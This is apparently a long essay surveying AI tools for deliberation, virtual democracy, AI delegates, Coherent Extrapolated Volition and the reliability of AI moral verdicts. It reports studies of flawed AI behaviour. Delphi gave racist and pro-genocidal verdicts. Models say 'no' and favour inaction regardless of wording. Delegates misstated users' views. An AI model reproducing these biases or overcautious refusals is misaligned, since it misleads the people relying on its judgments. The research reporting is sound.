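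The software also determines which statements people see. Most participants in large consultations vote on only a fraction of them, and Polis normally gives popular statements priority. After ten votes, a statement with which everyone has agreed gets 121 times the weight of one with which everyone has disagreed, if they are otherwise alike. (Between March 2025 and July 2026, a bug gave all statements equal weight.) Favoring popular statements helps in a search for common ground, but it is an odd way to survey a disagreement. The Computational Democracy Project's *Criticisms of the Methodology* acknowledges that people have reasonably asked whether Polis is for finding common ground or surveying disagreement.

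Gelauff advises organisers to do their own analysis after voting closes. That would help with the grouping, but it couldn't supply the missing votes on statements that few people saw.

### A short list with a guarantee

Polis can only select from statements that somebody has written. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, propose having a language model write new ones and using an algorithm to pick a short list, which they call a slate. Their method relies on two kinds of query:

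- A generative query takes a set of people and a number r, and asks for the statement whose r keenest supporters in that set like it as much as possible. More precisely, it maximises the r-th highest rating.
- A discriminative query asks how a particular person would rate a particular statement, given what that person has written.

Suppose there are n people and the slate will have k statements. Each statement should represent n/k people, rounded up or down. The algorithm sets r to that number, requests a statement, adds it to the slate and sets aside the r people predicted to rate it highest. It repeats this with the remaining people until the slate is full.

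Here is an example with six residents and three statements about speed limits, rated from 0 (captures my view very poorly) to 6 (exceptionally well). For simplicity, the language model has only four statements to choose from:

| Statement | Residents 1 and 2 | Residents 3 and 4 | Residents 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the limits to save lives | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Lower the limits to cut pollution | 3 | 6 | 0 |
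| Keep the limits | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Keep most limits, but enforce them near schools | 3 | 3 | 4 |

Each statement should represent two people, so the algorithm picks the statement whose second-highest rating is highest. Three statements tie at 6. If it takes the first, it sets aside residents 1 and 2, then picks the pollution statement for residents 3 and 4 and "keep the limits" for residents 5 and 6. Everyone then has a statement they rate at 6. A mediator looking for one text would choose the compromise about schools, which has the highest average and the highest minimum.

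Fish and colleagues call their guarantee balanced justified representation. A slate meets it if people can be assigned to its statements, about n/k to each, without leaving a group of at least n/k people who all rate their assigned statements below θ but would all rate the same possible statement at θ or higher. In the example, a slate of three versions of the compromise would fail because residents 1 and 2 would both rate the first statement at 6 but the compromise at only 3.

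A slate with one statement for lower limits and two versions of "keep the limits" would fail too. Four residents want lower limits, but only two can be assigned to that statement. The other two would be assigned to one they rate at 0, though both would rate either argument for lower limits at least 3.

To see why the algorithm always meets the guarantee, suppose some group did have a complaint about a missing statement. When the algorithm first set aside one of the group's members, the whole group was still there, so at least n/k people would have rated the missing statement at θ or higher. The generative query must have found a statement that did at least as well, so everyone set aside with it rates it at θ or higher. That includes the group's own member, who therefore has no complaint, contradicting the assumption that the group had one.

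According to *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), this was the only method so far with a provable guarantee of representation. But the proof assumes that the language model answers both queries perfectly. Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in a sequel also called *Generative Social Choice*, modified the algorithm to cope with errors. If predicted ratings can be wrong by up to one point, their guarantee rules out only complaints in which a group would rate a missing statement more than two points above the ones its members were assigned. They proved that no algorithm can do better with predictions that inaccurate.

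The sequel's version also limits the total number of words instead of the number of statements. If nine people hold one view and one person holds the opposite, a list that gives each view one ten-word statement makes the two look equally common. With a limit of 100 words, the sequel's guarantee requires that 90 go to the majority's view.

### Five statements about abortion

Fish and colleagues tried their method on abortion policy in August 2024. A sample of 100 US residents described their views at length, and GPT-4o answered the queries. Its predictions of how participants had rated sample statements were off by an average of 0.93 points on the seven-point scale. Of the five statements in the final slate, three favoured abortion rights, one opposed them, and one expressed discomfort with abortion but supported legal access to it in cases of special hardship.

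The researchers then showed the slate to 100 new people and assigned 20 to each statement so that their ratings were as high as possible. Eighty-four said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well". This is impressive because a single text on this subject would have to be either vague or unacceptable to many people.

It is less clear how much the algorithm contributed. When the researchers gave GPT-4o all the responses and asked for five representative statements, 78 people chose one of the top two ratings. The researchers also compared each slate with statements from the other. The largest group with a complaint had five members for the algorithm's slate and nine for the simple one, and a violation would have required 20. Boehmer and colleagues found a clearer advantage for their version over simple prompting in three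 sets of drug reviews and a Polis consultation in Bowling Green, Kentucky, but they used GPT-4o to estimate people's satisfaction instead of asking them.

People can also test a slate without trusting the model that produced it. Fish and colleagues suggest letting participants vote on the slate alongside one another's statements. If so many people prefer one of these statements that the guarantee is violated, the group rejects the slate. The test can miss an error because it covers only statements that someone proposed.

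### Seven minutes of questions

Other systems are designed to improve the participants' conversation and leave the describing to them. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* reports an experiment with 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies by text chat: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, requiring Medicaid recipients to work, or letting the police use live facial recognition in public. Before the discussion, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they thought, what they actually knew and how an opponent might reason. Others answered much the same questions in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

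A language model scored the discussions for the quality of their arguments, respect for other views and efforts to find agreement. Groups prepared by the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that had watched the video, so about 62 per cent of them scored above the median video group. They also scored 0.27 standard deviations higher than groups that had reflected in writing, and writing did not detectably improve on the video. The chatbot's advantage over the video was largest, at 0.38, in groups whose members had started on opposite sides. There was no detectable benefit in groups without opposing views, though there were only 88 of those.

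Overall, the chatbot did not change people's opinions more than writing or the video did. The average participant shifted by 0.73 points on a seven-point scale after using the chatbot, compared with 0.76 after writing and 0.79 after the video. But people who used the chatbot did more of their reconsidering before the discussion began. At that stage, they also reported more empathy for opponents than those who had written alone. The writing exercise left people with slightly more extreme positions than the video did.

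The same model, Gemma 4, played the chatbot and scored the discussions, so its scores might have been biased towards people who had picked up its way of talking. The researchers checked its scores against another model's and against human judgements of 108 messages, and found good agreement. The experiment did not test whether discussions that scored higher led to better decisions.

### Speaking for the dissenter

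In a group with unequal power, a person who disagrees may say nothing, however well prepared they are. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, with 96 participants in 24 groups. Each group had three members playing seniors and one playing a junior, who was in the minority. Their tasks included choosing whom to promote to team leader.

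In one version, a language model posted a question or counterargument in the chat every eight turns to challenge the emerging consensus. In the other, the junior could also send the model private messages, which it rephrased and posted as its own. The model also kept posting its own counterarguments, so the seniors could not tell which ones came from the junior. The researchers expected this to make juniors feel safer.

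The counterarguments alone improved the atmosphere and people's satisfaction. The disguised messages increased the juniors' participation, but the juniors felt less safe and less satisfied. Lee and colleagues warn that such a system can hide human dissent or lead others to discount it. That might explain the result, because seniors can easily dismiss an objection they believe came from a machine, and the junior has to watch them do it. The findings are tentative because the study included only 24 juniors. The disguise could help even less in a dispute about values, where it often matters to the others that a colleague sincerely holds the objection.

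### Practising on recorded voices

*Agora*, a system from researchers at MIT and Oxford (Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026), teaches people to look for agreement. An AI interviewer talked to 90 Americans about the minimum wage and about whether companies should hire domestic applicants before foreign ones. A user drafts a policy, and a language model predicts how strongly each interviewee would support it. The interviewees appear as avatars along a line from 0 to 100 per cent support. Clicking on an avatar plays up to 90 seconds of that person's own voice, with clips chosen to explain the predicted position. The user can then revise the policy and see whose predicted support changes.

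In a randomised trial with 44 students, the control group saw how predicted support changed but couldn't hear why. Students who could also hear the reasons reported better perspective-taking, and their policies acknowledged other viewpoints more. Ravi and colleagues call the study preliminary. It did not test whether the students became better at reaching agreement with real people.

The predictions matched the interviewees' stated positions 82 per cent of the time on the two original proposals, but nobody asked the interviewees about the students' revised policies. A student might therefore learn to raise a policy's predicted support without raising its actual support, especially with a $50 bonus for the policies with the most support. The recordings offer some protection, because a student can hear whether the clips support the prediction.

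### When a decision is due

A council learns more about a dispute from a slate than from a single statement. In the speed-limit example, the slate shows that four of the six residents want lower limits, and that they have two different reasons. The compromise about schools would hide both facts. But the council can't both lower the limits and leave them unchanged, and the slate doesn't include the one proposal that nobody rates below 3.

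The council also can't settle the matter by putting the slate to a vote. The algorithm assigns the same number of people to each statement, so if everyone votes for the statement that represents them, the result is a tie. Here "keep the limits" and each argument for lowering them would get two votes, even though the residents favour lower limits by four to two. The council would need to group the statements by policy or ask for full rankings, and would again have to choose an aggregation rule.

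Zaghouani (2026), in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, proposes a way to keep some of the advantages of both. A language model would draft a common text, and each draft would include a line listing the value conflicts it leaves unresolved. In the British group's statement on speed limits, for example, participants might read there that one member still wanted lower limits generally. Participants could see which contributions had influenced each clause, challenge clauses that misrepresented them, and refuse to ratify the result.

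Zaghouani has not yet tested this design with people. It scores drafts on predicted endorsement, on how well they cover the different camps, and on whether they omit important criticisms. He wants facilitators and participants' representatives to agree on a range for each criterion's weight before the discussion starts.

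## Can a machine work out what people would agree on without asking them?

People have to read a draft before deciding whether to ratify it, and few have time to do that for every decision about a kidney, a bypass or a speed limit. The Habermas Machine predicts how the members of a group would rank its drafts, then shows them the top-ranked ones and counts their actual votes. Some researchers have proposed acting on the predictions without holding a vote.

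### A vote among models of voters

In virtual democracy, a computer learns each person's preferences from a few dozen choices. When a new decision comes up, it fills in everybody's ballot and applies a voting rule. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, built such a system from the Moral Machine, a website that shows visitors a self-driving car with failed brakes and asks whom it should spare. They argue that society's opinions can stand in for ethical principles when even ethicists can't agree on the principles. Their data covered 1.3 million people and 18 million choices, and the system has four steps:

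1. Each person compares pairs of outcomes. A list of 23 features describes each outcome, including whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, and how many of them are, for example, pregnant women, athletes or dogs.
2. The computer finds the weights on these features that best explain that person's choices. An outcome's score is the weighted sum of its features.
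3. The computer averages everyone's weights into one summary model.
4. In an emergency, the car scores the available outcomes with the summary model and picks the highest.

The third step is needed because a car has a fraction of a second to act and cannot query a million models in that time. Noothigattu and colleagues meant the system only for cases where every technical way of avoiding the accident has failed and the law does not determine what to do.

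The scores predict choices by a formula much like the one inside a reward model:

P(A preferred to B) = Φ(score of A − score of B),

where Φ is the cumulative curve of the normal distribution. A lead of 1 point gives a probability of 84 per cent and a lead of 2 gives 98.

The system seems to remove the problem of choosing a voting rule. Its summary model implies a simulated population of voters, and Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the outcome with the highest score wins or ties for first under every rule that treats voters alike, treats options alike and never penalises an option for rising on a ballot. Plurality, the Borda count and the Copeland rule all qualify. The proof takes two outcomes, A and B, and compares each possible ballot with the one that swaps them and leaves everything else in place. If A has the higher score, a ballot that ranks A above B is always at least as common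 in the simulated population as its swapped version, so no such rule can rank B above A.

Real ballots need not have this property. In the bypass vote, more residents ranked the routes X, Y, Z than Y, X, Z, which favours X. But ten residents ranked them Y, Z, X and nobody ranked them X, Z, Y, which favours Y, so different rules picked different routes. The summary model removes this conflict by replacing the residents with many copies of one average resident whose rankings vary a little. The contested choice is now made in the third step, when the residents are averaged.

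Suppose the models of two people each score A 1 point above B, and the model of a third person scores B 3 points above A. A would win a vote two to one, but B's average score is a third of a point higher, so the summary model ranks B first. The third person doesn't necessarily care more than the others, since a large lead in these models means only that someone's choices were very consistent.

Such reversals were rare in the Moral Machine data. Noothigattu and colleagues compared the summary model's choice with a Borda count over the individual models in 3,000 test cases. The two matched 98 per cent of the time with two options and 95 per cent with ten. But both calculations start from the same individual models, so this agreement doesn't show whether either result matches what the 1.3 million people would have chosen. Those models may be rough, because Moral Machine visitors supplied about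 14 comparisons each. In a test with invented voters, the method found the right winner 84 per cent of the time with 30 comparisons from each voter.

Averaging can also make the same people lose repeatedly. If 60 per cent of people give a feature a weight of 1 and the rest give it −1, the average is 0.2, so the minority loses every time that feature decides the outcome. Instead of averaging, *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) simulated votes on 100 successive decisions, with a model of each country as a voter. It warns that its results do not show that such models are fit to automate moral reasoning.

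### Dividing donated food

Visitors to a website may answer carelessly, and their answers don't control any real cars. Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, tried virtual democracy with people who had a stake in the result. They worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit whose volunteers deliver surplus food from shops to food pantries, shelters and similar organisations. Its dispatchers each handled over 100 donations on a busy day. They often chose whichever recipient was convenient, and a fifth of the organisations were getting 70 per cent of the donations. Sending food to poorer areas would mean longer drives for the volunteers.

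The researchers recruited 23 participants from among staff, volunteers, donors and recipient organisations, and 15 finished. Each compared 40 to 50 pairs of possible recipients described by factors such as travel time, local poverty and weeks since the last donation. A computer learned a model of each participant's preferences from these choices. Participants could also write their own scoring rule, and later they saw explanations of both models and chose the one that represented them better. In this version, each chosen model ranks all the recipients for every new donation, and a Borda count combines the rankings without first averaging the models into one. A dispatcher then picks from the top twelve.

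Based on the individual figures in *WeBuildAI*, the learned models correctly predicted an average of 83 per cent of each person's answers to 50 new comparisons, and the participants' own rules predicted 78 per cent. The learned models' accuracy ranged from 94 per cent for one recipient organisation to 56 per cent for one volunteer, which is barely better than guessing. Such errors do less damage to a vote, where some of them cancel out, than to a prediction that everyone will agree. If a computer predicts each of five people correctly 83 per cent of the time, with independent errors, it gets all five right only 39 per cent of the time.

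Ten of the 15 participants chose the learned model over the rule they had written themselves. The director of a shelter and food pantry chose his own rule, even though it predicted only 76 per cent of his answers and the learned model predicted 90 per cent. He distrusted his answers because he thought policy should follow from principles, not case-by-case decisions. Another participant found that she had sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones, and after reflecting decided that size should not matter. Several said that comparing pairs felt emotional because it made them think of real organisations, and one of them said that writing rules felt "robotic". So the two methods may have brought out different views in the same person, and a model's accuracy doesn't show which of those views the computer ought to predict.

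All but one participant wanted unequal votes. On average, they gave the staff 46 per cent of the voting power, recipient organisations 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11. Even most donors gave their own group the least. Lee and colleagues report that participants trusted the resulting algorithm, thought it fair and felt more sympathy for the organisation. In a test on past donations, the algorithm distributed food more equitably than the dispatchers had, and the deliveries were no less efficient.

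This is the best evidence that people can accept a simulated vote, but it comes from a small group of volunteers who spent hours in interviews with the people who built the system. The clients who eat the food took no part, and the researchers relied on staff at the recipient organisations to speak for them, partly because clients rarely know how the food reaches them.

### Delegates that write and argue

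Eight factors may be enough to describe a food pantry, but nobody has a similar list for abortion or immigration. A language model can instead work from what a person has written. *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making* (Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025) used data from the Habermas Machine project to train delegates to stand in for people at the critique stage. Each delegate received the person's opinion on the question, the draft group statement, and the person's opinions and critiques on other questions. Those past opinions and critiques helped the delegate much more than demographic details such as age, income and party did.

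In a discussion of a wealth tax, one participant accepted the tax but warned that a severe one would drive rich people abroad. The larger trained delegate made the same point, but the smaller one left out the warning and wrote that the draft captured "the nuances of the issue well".

Jarrett and colleagues count a delegate as a good representative if substituting it for the person leads to a group result that the participants would value equally, even if the delegate's words differ from the person's. They replaced either one member's critique or everyone's with a delegate's, had the mediator revise the statement, and used a model to predict how much the members would agree with the revision. Predicted agreement fell significantly with untrained delegates, but little or not at all with trained ones.

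This test has two weaknesses. No participant judged a delegate or the statement it helped to produce, although the researchers say that human endorsement is the strongest test of a representative. The mediator also tends to disregard unusual critiques. A delegate could therefore misstate a lone dissenter's objection and still count as a good representative, because the statement would have ignored the objection anyway. This is tolerable in a simulation for testing new procedures, which is what Jarrett and colleagues want delegates for, but it would not justify misrepresenting a dissenter in a real decision.

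*Habermolt* describes a public website where AI delegates handle the whole discussion for their users. Each delegate interviews its user and keeps notes on their views. At intervals it joins the open discussions it has enough notes for, writes an opinion, and ranks the proposed group statements written by other delegates. The site uses the Schulze method to pick the winning statement. Users need not know any of this has happened, but they can correct their delegate's notes, opinions and rankings afterwards. When *Habermolt* appeared in May 2026, the site had 159 delegates and about 2,400 opinions.

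Nobody directly tested how well the agents matched their users, but there are signs that the match was poor. On a measure of similarity in meaning, two opinions in the same discussion scored 0.745 on average when agents wrote from their notes, compared with 0.649 when they had first interviewed their users on the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written from notes opened with the same four words. Agents that users ran themselves, presumably on a wider range of models, wrote opinions that were just as similar, and longer notes did not make opinions more distinctive. The comparison with topic interviews is rough because only 33 opinions came from them, but it suggests that an agent with little information about its user writes what a language model would write for anybody.

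Noothigattu and colleagues expect the effects of careless answers to shrink as the number of voters grows, which should happen if the mistakes are random. But if every delegate is biased in the same direction, adding more delegates won't cancel out the bias.

Of 91 people whose agents the site hosted, only 8 ever revised one of their agent's opinions. The others may have been content or may never have looked. Those who did complain often said that the agent had put their view too strongly or left out another side of it. For example, one agent called AI "essential" infrastructure when its user preferred "supporting". The site's instructions may partly explain this, since they told agents to state a clear position and forbade words like "however". Correcting an agent's notes also changes only its future opinions, so anything it has already written on similar topics stays until the user finds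 it.

### What people would want if they knew more

A perfect delegate would still reproduce its user's ignorance and bad temper. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposed a far more ambitious goal for a future superhuman AI. It begins with a man who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. The man has decided on box A, but Yudkowsky says his volition is for box B, because he would ask for it if he knew where the diamond was.

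The AI would extend this to all of humanity. It would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish to be, and had "grown up farther together". It would then act where these extrapolated wishes agree. A strong and settled wish of 10 per cent of people could block a weak and confused wish of 60 per cent, so this is not a majority vote. The AI would need more agreement to bring something about than to prevent it, and would act more cautiously the harder it would be to explain a wish to the person who supposedly has it. If the predictions became too chaotic, it would stop instead of guessing. Yudkowsky meant this as a starting point, and one of the first things the AI would check is whether the extrapolated people would want a different procedure.

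Such a system can settle a disagreement about values only if people's views would converge under these conditions and the AI can compute where they would end up, and either could be true without the other.

### Would views converge?

There is some reason to hope that people would agree more if they learned more. The weekend of discussion in Dallas brought Democrats and Republicans closer on most of the proposals that had divided them, and decades of learning might bring people much closer still. Yudkowsky also points to how much moral opinion has improved, for instance on racial segregation.

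But even if Grace and Henry knew more, they might still trade off lives and hours differently. People could even disagree more if they became who they wish to be, since a believer may wish for firmer faith and a sceptic for fewer illusions. Their conclusions may also depend on which arguments they hear first, and in whose company. Yudkowsky accepts that different possible future versions of the same person would probably answer a hard enough question differently.

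He imagines al-Qaeda terrorists who are building such an AI and are honest enough to fear their own mistakes. He suggests they could accept his procedure because they would expect everyone who knew more to become a Muslim. He could accept it too, though he does not expect this. He means the example to show that enemies need not fight over how to program the AI. But the two sides agree for incompatible reasons, like the two duellists, and at least one side is wrong about what it is agreeing to.

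Yudkowsky can reply that his proposal does not need people to converge on everything, because the AI leaves matters open where they don't. That restraint is valuable in an AI with enormous power, but it would leave an arbiter with no answer to the very disputes people most want settled. In the meantime, existing law, such as the law on abortion, stays in force.

### Could anyone compute the result?

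Even if people's views would converge, a machine would still have to work out where. Yudkowsky thought ordinary programming could never do this, so the AI would have to learn how to extrapolate, perhaps from a complete readout of each person's brain. He called social interaction "probably intractable for real-world prediction", though no more so than individual volition, and he acknowledged that the technical problem might be too hard or even ill-defined.

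Systems that predict people have improved enormously since 2004 and will keep improving. Lee and colleagues could check predictions about a volunteer by asking her 50 more questions and counting the errors. But no one can interview the person she would become after a century of reflection, so predictions about what that person would say can't be checked the same way. A model could get steadily better at predicting what the volunteer will say next week without anyone learning how well it predicts what she would say after that century.

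Yudkowsky considers appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and either approve it or stop the AI. But he points out that an American from 1800 who was shown the year 2000 would have been appalled by interracial marriage, as would even many abolitionists. If moral progress continues, some of the right answers will horrify us too, so a horrified judge could not tell from that reaction whether the outcome was progress or a malfunction.

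The AI could also mistake a failed extrapolation for convergence. If it extrapolated people's views with a language model that behaved like *Habermolt*'s agents, those views might appear to converge only because the model had written similar words for everyone.

### An agreement nobody made

Suppose a machine correctly predicts that, after a month of discussion, Emma and Fred would agree to give half their holiday money to charity. Fred has not had that discussion and wants to keep the money. It is not obvious that an agreement he would have made gives him any reason to donate.

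In a 1973 essay on Rawls's thought experiment, the American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all. If the owner of a painting would have sold it for $100 on Monday but discovers on Tuesday that it is valuable, a buyer can't demand it for $100 on Wednesday on the ground that the owner would have accepted on Monday. Correctly predicting what the owner would have agreed to doesn't give the buyer a right to the painting.

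Dworkin also explained why people appeal to hypothetical agreements anyway. In his example, two poker players discover mid-hand that a card is missing. One wants to abandon the hand, but the other, who is winning, refuses. The first might naturally tell him that he would have agreed to abandon it if they had discussed the possibility beforehand. On Dworkin's account, the point of saying this is that abandoning the hand is so plainly fair that only someone about to win would object, not that he is bound by a promise he never made.

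A predicted agreement may therefore be evidence of what is fair, even if it binds nobody. How good the evidence is depends on why people would agree. Fred's predicted agreement is some evidence if an argument he hasn't heard would change his mind, but none if he would give in because he was tired of the subject. A prediction that he would agree does not distinguish these cases unless it includes the reason. In the first case, the machine can show Fred the argument today. He can then judge it for himself, and the prediction adds little beyond a reason to listen.

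Yudkowsky comes close to Dworkin when he writes about ordinary life. He says that if a friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, we should accept that, and that we shouldn't believe a politician who claims to follow someone's volition over that person's protests. His reason is that humans extrapolate badly and enjoy running other people's lives. An AI might do neither, so he suggests that different precautions apply to it. Dworkin's painting example shows that this reason is incomplete, because the owner is entitled to refuse to sell however well the buyer can predict what he would have done on Monday.

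Hypothetical consent has more force when nobody can give actual consent. A surgeon operates on an unconscious patient because the patient would want it, and stops relying on that guess when the patient wakes up. Similarly, there is no time to hold a vote when a car's brakes fail, or a meeting about each of 100 food donations. But people can still say beforehand whether they accept the procedure, and the two cases of virtual democracy differ on this. The participants at 412 Food Rescue chose the models that would stand in for them and helped to decide how many votes each group should have, so only the individual rankings were hypothetical. The Moral Machine's visitors said what a car should do in an imaginary accident, but nobody asked them whether real cars should follow their answers. A pedestrian whom such a car might hit may never have seen the website.

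## Are AI verdicts on moral and political questions reliable and neutral?

Most people who consult an AI system about right and wrong describe a problem, such as a friend who cheated in an exam, and ask what they should do, rather than asking it to simulate a vote. Judging the answer requires a standard, which could be the majority's opinion, readers' approval, the system's own answer when the question is reworded, or the moral truth, if there is one.

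These ways of checking an AI system's verdicts all have drawbacks. Agreement with the majority doesn't make a verdict right, since majorities have supported racial segregation. Readers may approve of an answer because it is well written or because they already agreed with it. Nobody has an answer key for contested moral questions, though almost everyone would count approval of genocide as an error. A consistency test can detect some errors without an answer key, because if a system answers "yes" to a question and "no" to the same question in different words, at least one answer is wrong, even if we don't know which. But the test can't detect a wrong answer that the system gives every time.

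### Predicting the crowd

Delphi, which the Allen Institute for AI put online in October 2021, is a language model that returns short moral verdicts on situations people type in. It labels killing a bear "wrong", killing one to save a child "okay", and killing one to please a child "wrong". In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) describe training it on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations, mainly from educated white Americans. They took this approach from a procedure Rawls proposed in 1951, which looks for patterns in many people's judgements of particular cases instead of starting from principles.

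Delphi matched the participants' judgements 92.8 per cent of the time on situations it had not seen before, compared with 79.5 per cent for GPT-4 and 60.2 per cent for GPT-3. GPT-3's score rose to 82.8 per cent when its instructions included some examples, which suggests that much of its shortfall was probably due to a lack of information about how these participants tended to answer.

The 92.8 per cent figure is also weak evidence about disputes, because people broadly agree on many of the situations, such as ignoring a friend's phone call. Where people disagree, scoring against a single correct label treats the minority's view as an error. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* finds a similar limit in MedEthEx, an early system that learned from one medical ethicist's verdicts on cases such as a patient refusing treatment. The system needed a definite answer for every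 case, so it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed.

Visitors to Delphi's website soon found worse problems. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi judged it okay to spend $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children, but wasteful to spend $15 billion. People also easily got racist, sexist and pro-genocidal verdicts from it. The website added a disclaimer within days and later required users to accept a set of terms.

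Jiang and colleagues then tested Delphi against the Universal Declaration of Human Rights instead of the crowd's judgments. They combined 38 rights with 213 kinds of people to make about 8,000 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi failed to affirm 1.3 per cent of the statements overall, and about 6 per cent of those about people identified by wealth or class, such as the poor and the homeless. When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the overall failure rate fell to 0.2 per cent. Some of the failures may therefore have described how the world treats poor people. Delphi also called it normal to eat with the left hand in India, where many people find this offensive.

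*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objects to the whole approach because averaging people's judgements is no substitute for the open-ended debate through which they work out what is ethical. Jiang and colleagues agree that Delphi describes moral opinion and does not prescribe moral truth. But when Delphi answers "it's wrong", that reads like a verdict. A more accurate output would be "most of the Americans we asked would call this wrong", which someone in the minority could accept without changing their mind.

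Other researchers start from principles. Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, designed an adjudicator that receives conflicting reports from other machines and uses formal logic to reach a recommendation, with a justification that a computer can check step by step. This is close to what Leibniz wanted and has the same limit, since the method begins with people choosing an ethical theory. The researchers claim only that the recommendation is correct given the principles chosen.

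Jiang and colleagues want to combine the two approaches. One of their experimental versions checks Delphi's verdicts against ten general moral rules, including a rule against killing, and looks for the set of judgements with the fewest contradictions. This version can catch a favourable verdict on genocide for the greater good, but it is less useful when people disagree about which rule should take priority.

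### Advice that readers prefer

*AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (Dillion, Mondal and colleagues, 2025) compared people's ratings of moral advice from GPT-4o and from "The Ethicist", a New York Times column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They rated GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance.

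The headline overstates what the experiment showed. Raters can say which advice seems more correct to them, but people who need an ethicist may not be good judges of whether the advice is correct. Style may also explain part of the result. In an earlier study, *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024), 299 American adults rated moral evaluations by people and by GPT-4 without knowing which were which. *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* replied that the model's writing style accounts for its apparent superiority, and noted that university students wrote the human answers.

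*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* reports a pilot study that tried to remove this difference. The researchers gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate and had it answer 20 dilemmas from his column. Knowledge at Wharton describes the judges as 18 clergy and academics, 69 business students and 100 people recruited online. All three groups thought highly of the advice, and those who saw both versions could not tell the model's answers from Appiah's.

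These studies show that a language model can write moral advice that experienced people find as useful as a professional's, but they are weaker evidence that it can arbitrate disputes. A person who asks for advice usually wants help in thinking, and two different replies may both help. In a dispute somebody loses, and the loser's rating of the verdict will depend partly on having lost. None of these studies asked people to rate a decision that went against them.

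### The same dilemma in different words

Language models tend to answer "no" to moral questions, even when doing so means contradicting themselves, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*. In one example, you are on an important call when your roommate has a serious problem. Answering "no" both when asked whether you leave the call to help and when asked whether you stay on the call rather than help is contradictory.

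*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared how four language models and 285 Americans responded to 13 moral dilemmas and 9 problems of cooperation. The models were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1, and the dilemmas included whether to allow medically assisted suicide and whether to report wrongdoing at work (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). The models recommended inaction more often than the people did, and they also favoured the answer "no", regardless of what "no" meant. In the problems of cooperation, they were more altruistic than the people.

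Asking each question both ways round separates the two biases. A model might answer "yes" 20 per cent of the time to "Should I leave the call?" and 40 per cent of the time to "Should I stay on the call?" It would then be recommending leaving in 20 per cent of answers to the first question and 60 per cent of answers to the second. The average, 40 per cent, shows a mild preference for inaction. The 40-point gap is due entirely to the wording.

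The biases persisted when Cheung and colleagues rewrote the dilemmas and when they used everyday ones from an internet forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. They then compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version that developers had trained to be a good chatbot showed both biases strongly, but the version trained only to predict text and the one trained on data from psychology experiments did not. This suggests that teaching a model to give answers people approve of can make it less consistent, which is a problem for anyone who judges moral advice by whether people approve of it.

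An arbiter with these biases would favour whoever wrote the question. A council might get one verdict by asking whether to build a bypass and another by asking whether to leave the roads as they are. Even with balanced wording, a preference for inaction favours the side that wants no change. In a dispute about whether to change the law on assisted suicide, that preference would have the same effect as a political opinion.

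In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' choices depended heavily even on details such as whether the options were labelled "Case 1" and "Case 2" or "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier findings about the models' moral preferences do not hold. Xu, Zhu and Yan ran 50,400 trials in which nine models faced dilemmas about people with different legally protected characteristics. All nine showed significant biases. Which groups they favoured depended on the model and the dilemma, so a hospital choosing between two kidney patients might get different answers from different models.

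The models in Cheung and colleagues' study are now old, and later ones may be more consistent. Harvard's *Trusting AI with Ethical Questions?* (2026) describes a newer study in which Sarah Hubbard, David Kidd and Andrei Stupu compared GPT, DeepSeek, Llama and Claude models with people. It suggests that the models may be following something like the first of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. That rule does not help the hospital decide who should get the kidney, because one of the patients will come to harm whatever it does.

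### Would a panel of models do better?

Letting several models discuss a case, as panels of judges do, may not average out such biases. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, tested this by having models choose investments and grade other models' answers, two tasks with no moral content. When the models' outputs contained little randomness, a modest initial bias grew into a biased consensus within a round or two.

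Okawa explains this with a model that physicists use for magnets. Let m be the panel's average opinion, from −1 (everyone against) to 1 (everyone in favour). In its simplest form, the next round's average is

tanh(c × m + b),

where tanh is an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between −1 and 1, c is how strongly panel members conform to each other, and b is their initial bias, both measured relative to the randomness in their answers. Start with an evenly divided panel and a slight bias of 0.05. If c is 0.5, the average settles at about 0.1, which means that 55 per cent are in favour. If c is 1.5, it climbs to 0.88, or 94 per cent in favour. The bias is the same in both cases, but once c exceeds 1 the members' agreement feeds on itself.

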